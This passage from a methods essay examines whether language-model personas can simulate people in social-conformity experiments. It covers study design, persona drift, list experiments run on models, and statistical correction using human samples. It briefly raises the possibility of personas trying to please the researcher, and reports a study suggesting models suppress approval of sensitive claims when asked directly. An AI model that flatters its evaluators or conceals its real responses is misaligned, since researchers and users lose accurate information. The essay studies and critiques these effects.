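An experiment to measure all three quantities could start with the nurses in the opening example. Suppose researchers ask 8,000 nurses to sign a petition for the local tax and tell a randomly chosen half, truthfully, that most nurses at their hospital have signed. The researchers record who signs, and a week later they ask the nurses in a separate survey whether they signed. The signatures give *H*, and the survey answers give *H* − *u*.

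The researchers should separately vary the audience for the act and the audience for the report. If the hospital posts the names of some signatories and keeps others confidential, a larger effect among the public signatories points to normative influence. To vary the audience for the report, the researchers can have some nurses answer an interviewer and others fill in an unsigned form. Private opinions leave no signature, so a list experiment or randomised response would have to replace the record, and the estimates would be considerably less precise.

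The researchers then build a persona for each nurse from answers she gave before she saw the petition, and give it every version of the request, each in a separate conversation. Shao and colleagues used the same arrangement for their climate messages. Checking the personas' overall signing rate is not enough. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) finds, for a fixed panel of personas in strategic games, that overall rates can be easy to match even when estimates of how the panel responds to a treatment remain imprecise.

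The size of the human sample limits what such a study can detect. If 20% of nurses sign after the plain request and 30% after hearing about their colleagues, 4,000 nurses in each group give a margin of error of about 1.9 points, barely enough to detect an overstatement of 2 points. Showing that personas and people respond alike also requires a large enough human sample. Shao and colleagues calculate that even a perfect simulation needs about 540 people per group in the human experiment to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 SD, or about 136 with a margin of 0.20 SD.

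*S* also depends on how the researcher builds the persona. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) re-ran 12 human studies with ten models and four designs: no persona, an instruction to act as a study participant, demographics, and a backstory. They scored each combination of model and design by the probability that its data and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and in which direction. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory instead of no persona raised its score from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual judgement but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. A second score measured agreement on effect sizes, with 1 as perfect agreement, and no combination exceeded 0.30. Researchers who try several designs and publish the one with the smallest gap will understate the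 typical error, so they should choose the design before seeing the human results.

### What each explanation predicts

If the personas' effect differs from the human one, further versions of the prompt can help show why. One version contains the answer without attributing it to anybody, as in Hu and Qu's experiment. Another replaces familiar material with something new, because models can react to a famous study instead of the pressure, as gpt-oss-120B did when the prompt named Asch. A third reverses the message, so that personas read that few colleagues have signed. Li and Ji showed a reversed version only to personas, but here some nurses should also read one, at hospitals where it is true.

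| Explanation | Main comparison | What the extra checks should show |
|---|---|---|
| People hide their response | Records show a larger effect than reports; personas match the records | Reports move towards the records on an unsigned form |
| People don't notice their response | Same as above | Reports stay the same on an unsigned form |
| Personas copy people's self-reports | Personas match the reports, not the records | Personas also match the reports on other behaviours that people misreport |
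| Personas give way too easily to other people | Personas exceed the records | The effect shrinks when nobody is named as the source |
| Personas repeat any answer in the prompt | Personas exceed the records | The effect persists without a source |
| Personas recognise the study | Personas differ from the records, perhaps matching published results | The effect changes with unfamiliar material |
| Personas try to please the researcher | Personas exceed the records | The effect follows hints about the expected result |
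| The message changes who the model is playing | Personas exceed or fall short of the records | Fixed traits, such as place of birth, differ between versions |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, as in the camera example, where people under-report and personas overstate. The checks are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table, because people respond to unattributed answers too, such as a box already ticked on a form. A persona's reaction to an unattributed answer is an error only if people don't share it, so some nurses should also see the version with the unattributed answer.

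### Promising a model anonymity

Comparing people's public and anonymous answers can reveal what they hide, but the same comparison means much less for a persona. A persona has no real signature or past purchase to conceal, and the researcher receives the model's answer in the same way whether or not the prompt promises secrecy. The promise can still change the answer, as any other text in the prompt can.

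Bito and colleagues simulated a fruit vote and made it public or private by changing one sentence. They told the model either that its name and vote were "recorded and visible to all other group members" or that the ballot was secret. This is a reasonable way to describe a character's situation. People have less reason to follow colleagues on a secret ballot, and a good simulated user should react to the description about as much as people react to the real thing. But the reaction doesn't show that the persona's secret vote is its honest one. A third version that didn't mention secrecy would help, because the word "secret" might itself affect the vote.

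A promise made to the respondent is even harder to interpret than one made to a character in a story. When Chapala and colleagues told simulated voters that nobody would judge their answers, GPT-4.1-mini's answers moved further towards the socially approved ones. In people, this might suggest that the promise had made them suspicious, but in a model it may only mean that text about judgement tends to precede careful answers.

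Bito and colleagues also measured how Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues in the scenario had seen the room where the fruit would stand. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, and they became similar only near the output. Separate normative and informational processes would produce this pattern, but so might any two sentences on different subjects, in this case ballots and wall colours. The researchers didn't compare them with sentences unrelated to conformity.

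### List experiments on models

List experiments let people admit to something without saying so directly. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, without personas. Each model saw four statements and reported only how many it agreed with. Two were true (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two were false (two plus two equals five, the Earth is flat). A longer list added one sensitive statement: that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Chupilkin collected 100 answers to each list, shuffling the statements every time, and took the difference in average counts as the rate of agreement with the added statement.

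When asked directly, Sonnet rejected all four sensitive statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the one about surveillance. In the lists, Sonnet and Gemini showed some agreement with all four, but GPT-5 again agreed only with the surveillance statement. Adding an obviously false statement, that the Sun rises in the west, didn't raise any model's count, so the models weren't just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

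Chupilkin interprets the difference for Sonnet and Gemini as approval that the models suppress when asked directly, though not as evidence of beliefs in the human sense. Suppression is a doubtful explanation because these lists don't hide the response to the sensitive statement. Anyone who knows that exactly two of the four basic statements are true can tell that a count of three includes the sensitive one. A human list experiment protects respondents because the researcher doesn't know which of them own a bicycle or drink coffee.

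The format could be a simpler explanation. When "torture can sometimes be justified" appears in a list with statements about dolphins and the shape of the Earth, a model may treat it as a claim that holds if a single exception is conceivable. A direct question may instead trigger a trained refusal. The false statement about the Sun can't rule this out because it isn't debatable. A harmless but debatable statement, such as "Interrupting someone can sometimes be justified", would be a better control. If models agreed with it more often in a list than when asked directly, the format would be the likely cause.

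The 100 answers also come from one model rather than 100 respondents. Collecting more answers would give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers this way to this prompt, but would not show how many people hold the view.

For simulated users, list experiments are most useful as a further comparison with people. Suppose 20% of people say, when asked directly, that they have changed a political opinion because of their friends, while a list experiment puts the share at 35%. Personas that give 20% both times reproduce people's direct answers but not the effect of the question format. Personas that give 20% and 35% reproduce both, which would help someone predict the results of either survey. Even then, the extra 15 points wouldn't be real changes of opinion that the personas were hiding. The paired statements that Okada and colleagues gave their personas could be used in the same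 way if people answered them too.

### When the pressure changes the person

A persona's description specifies only some of its traits, and the model infers the others from the rest of the prompt, including the social pressure. Mentioning a simulated nurse's friends can therefore change who she is, which would not happen with a real nurse.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual one. Raising the price in the prompt also raised the model's estimates of what the customer had paid last time and what competing products cost. These estimates are reasonable for ordinary shops, where prices tend to rise together, but an experiment is supposed to change only one price. Real respondents bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases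 first increased and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

Friends' opinions should cause the same problem, because people tend to resemble their friends. If a prompt says that all of a nurse's friends oppose the tax, a model may infer that she never strongly supported it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the nurses who support the tax are firm and half are wavering.

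| Still support the tax | Friends not mentioned | Friends oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters | 95% | 90% |
| Wavering supporters | 70% | 50% |
| All, half of each kind | 82.5% | 70% |
| All, if the model assumes 80% are wavering | | 58% |

The friends' true effect is 12.5 points. If their opposition also leads the model to play a wavering nurse 80% of the time, the measured effect is 24.5 points, and nearly half of it comes from the change in which kind of nurse the model plays. The simulation would therefore overstate conformity even if the model predicted each kind of nurse's reaction exactly.

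Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, use "user drift" to mean a change in the simulated people between versions of an experiment. Let *L* be the traits that the persona states, *X* all the traits of the person, and *A* the version of the experiment. Random assignment gives the real groups the same mix of people, P(*X* | *L*), but the model draws its people from P(*X* | *A*, *L*), which can differ between versions.

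To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask about traits that the experiment can't have changed. In one test, they gave personas only an age and a sex, then showed them one of two leading statements, each favouring a different answer to a political question. In separate conversations, they then asked about the personas' race, citizenship, party and other views. They measured the difference between the two sets of answers by adding up the differences in each answer's share and halving the total. If 40% of personas call themselves Republicans after one statement and 60% after the other, and the rest call themselves Democrats, the result is 0.2. Before the researchers added more details to the personas, the answers differed substantially in most models. The same happened in many models when a persona discussed a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it.

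Some of these questions are unsuitable for a study of conformity. A persona that gives in to a leading statement may also adjust the party it names, as a real person might. That adjustment would be part of the response to pressure, not evidence that the persona had become a different person. Questions about race or place of birth are safer. Any two batches of answers will also differ a little by chance, so researchers should compare the drift with the difference between two batches from the same version.

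Adding details to the persona can reduce drift, but only some details help. In the political test, drift in several models rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when they added religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic. In the conversations about books and films, extra details helped some models but made little difference to gpt-oss-20B. In the nurse study, the most useful detail would be how firmly she supported the tax before anyone mentioned her friends. The estimated effects also changed with the first added details and then stabilized, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates.

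Extra details can distort a simulation because, as Gui and Toubia point out, anything in the prompt becomes more prominent than it would be in life. For example, a shopper may not think about rival brands until the prompt lists their prices. Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experimental design, including that the price was varied on purpose, which improved the results of every model they tested. In a conformity study, however, describing the design also reveals that the study is about conformity, and Bose's results show that this can go badly wrong. Researchers could run a version that discloses the design as an additional check, but using it as the main simulation would be risky.

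The same problem arises when researchers change the persona instead of the pressure, for example to compare agreeable users with disagreeable ones. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can also change the colour of phone case the user chooses. This can happen even when the model describes its assigned attitude correctly. If the prompt states explicitly that the user has no colour preference, researchers can test whether unrelated choices stay the same.

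### Correcting simulations with a small human sample

Even if personas are biased, they may contain some information about how people respond. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and use the first to remove the bias of the second. For an average, one such estimate is

human average − λ × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for all personas).

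The estimate of a treatment effect works the same way. In an invented example, a message moves 400 real people by 10 points. The model predicts 13 points for them and 12 points for 10,000 personas from the wider population. By the model's predictions, the 400 are 1 point more responsive than the population, so with λ = 1 the corrected estimate is 10 − (13 − 12) = 9 points. The model's general exaggeration cancels out because it affects both predictions. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are worthless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human result.

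For this method, the people and the personas must represent the same population, or the researcher must be able to reweight them so that they do. The model must not have learned from these people's answers. Its predictions don't have to be accurate, but the human sample must be large enough to estimate their errors reliably.

Without such a correction, even small errors can heavily bias the estimated effect if they depend on the treatment. If a model's answers are 1 point too high with the message and 1 point too low without it, they are right on average, but the estimated effect is 2 points too large. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

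The gains so far are modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study started with 100 human answers and gained up to 14%. This is about what the mathematics predicts for weak individual forecasts. With unlimited personas, *n* people are worth

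*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people, where *r* is the correlation between the predicted and actual answers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an average correlation of 0.20, which would add about 4%. Even a correlation of 0.50 would add only a third.

The correction also cannot remove human misreporting. In the camera example, correcting the personas with survey answers would move their effect from 12 points to 5, further from the true effect of 10, whereas correcting them with sales records would move it to 10.

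A more ambitious approach is to learn the relationship between simulated and human answers from past experiments and apply it to a new one. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows that this works under two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that, given a person's background and simulated answer, knowing whether they received the message does not improve the prediction of their human answer. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human answers is the same in the new experiment as in the past ones.

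In their test on a public archive of experiments from the website Upworthy, the uncorrected model recovered only 39% of the human effect, and a flexible correction closed the gap. In the archive of 70 survey experiments, however, GPT-4's estimates were roughly double the human effects, so a correction learned in one setting could increase the error in another.

Social pressure could easily violate surrogacy. Suppose that real nurses sign more often when the hospital will post their names, but a persona gives the same answer either way. Posting the names then affects people through a pathway that the simulated answers don't capture. In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, the corrected estimate missed about 40% of any effect through such a pathway.

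Researchers can check the surrogacy assumption on past experiments by comparing the corrected predictions with the human averages, separately for people who did and didn't receive the message. A mismatch refutes the assumption, but the two can match in past experiments even if the assumption fails for a new kind of message. Companies would most like to avoid paying for human participants when they test new kinds of messages, but that is also when they have the least evidence that the correction works.

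Persson and colleagues also recommend averaging several answers per persona, because random variation in single answers can shrink the corrected effect. In the simplest case, if this variation is as large as the real differences between personas with similar backgrounds, using one answer per persona halves the effect, while averaging nine preserves 90% of it.

### Using simulations only to explore

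Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by using personas to decide what to test on people and basing their conclusions only on the human results. They might learn from a simulation of the nurse experiment that the petition is confusing, or that one description of the colleagues is more promising than another. If the simulation is wrong, they waste an experiment rather than make a false claim about nurses.

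*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) supports this use, finding that simulated participants can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how much it varies between groups. However, Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui and colleagues' large replication of psychology experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

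At those rates, a significant simulated result wouldn't help in choosing messages. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate messages work. About 8 of them would get a significant result, but so would about 75 of the 90 that don't work. Only about one in ten of the messages selected this way would work, the same as in a random choice. The two rates are the highest among the models tested and may come from different models, so other simulators may do better.

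Ranking the messages and testing only the top few on people makes better use of the simulation, since GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects in the 70-experiment archive. But *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* notes that GPT-4 did worse on megastudies, which are closer to this task because they test many interventions against the same outcome. Small effects are especially hard to rank. In another set of simulations that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. Many social-norm messages have small effects, including on people's intentions to speak out about the climate.

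If researchers screen messages on personas and test only the remaining ones on people, the human tests will catch messages that work only on personas. The researchers will still miss messages that work only on people, because they will have already discarded them. In the American climate experiment, Sonnet's personas changed their beliefs about other people less than a fifth as much as real respondents did, so a screen based on those beliefs could have rejected a message that clearly changed them in people. Testing a few randomly chosen rejected messages on people would show how often this happens.
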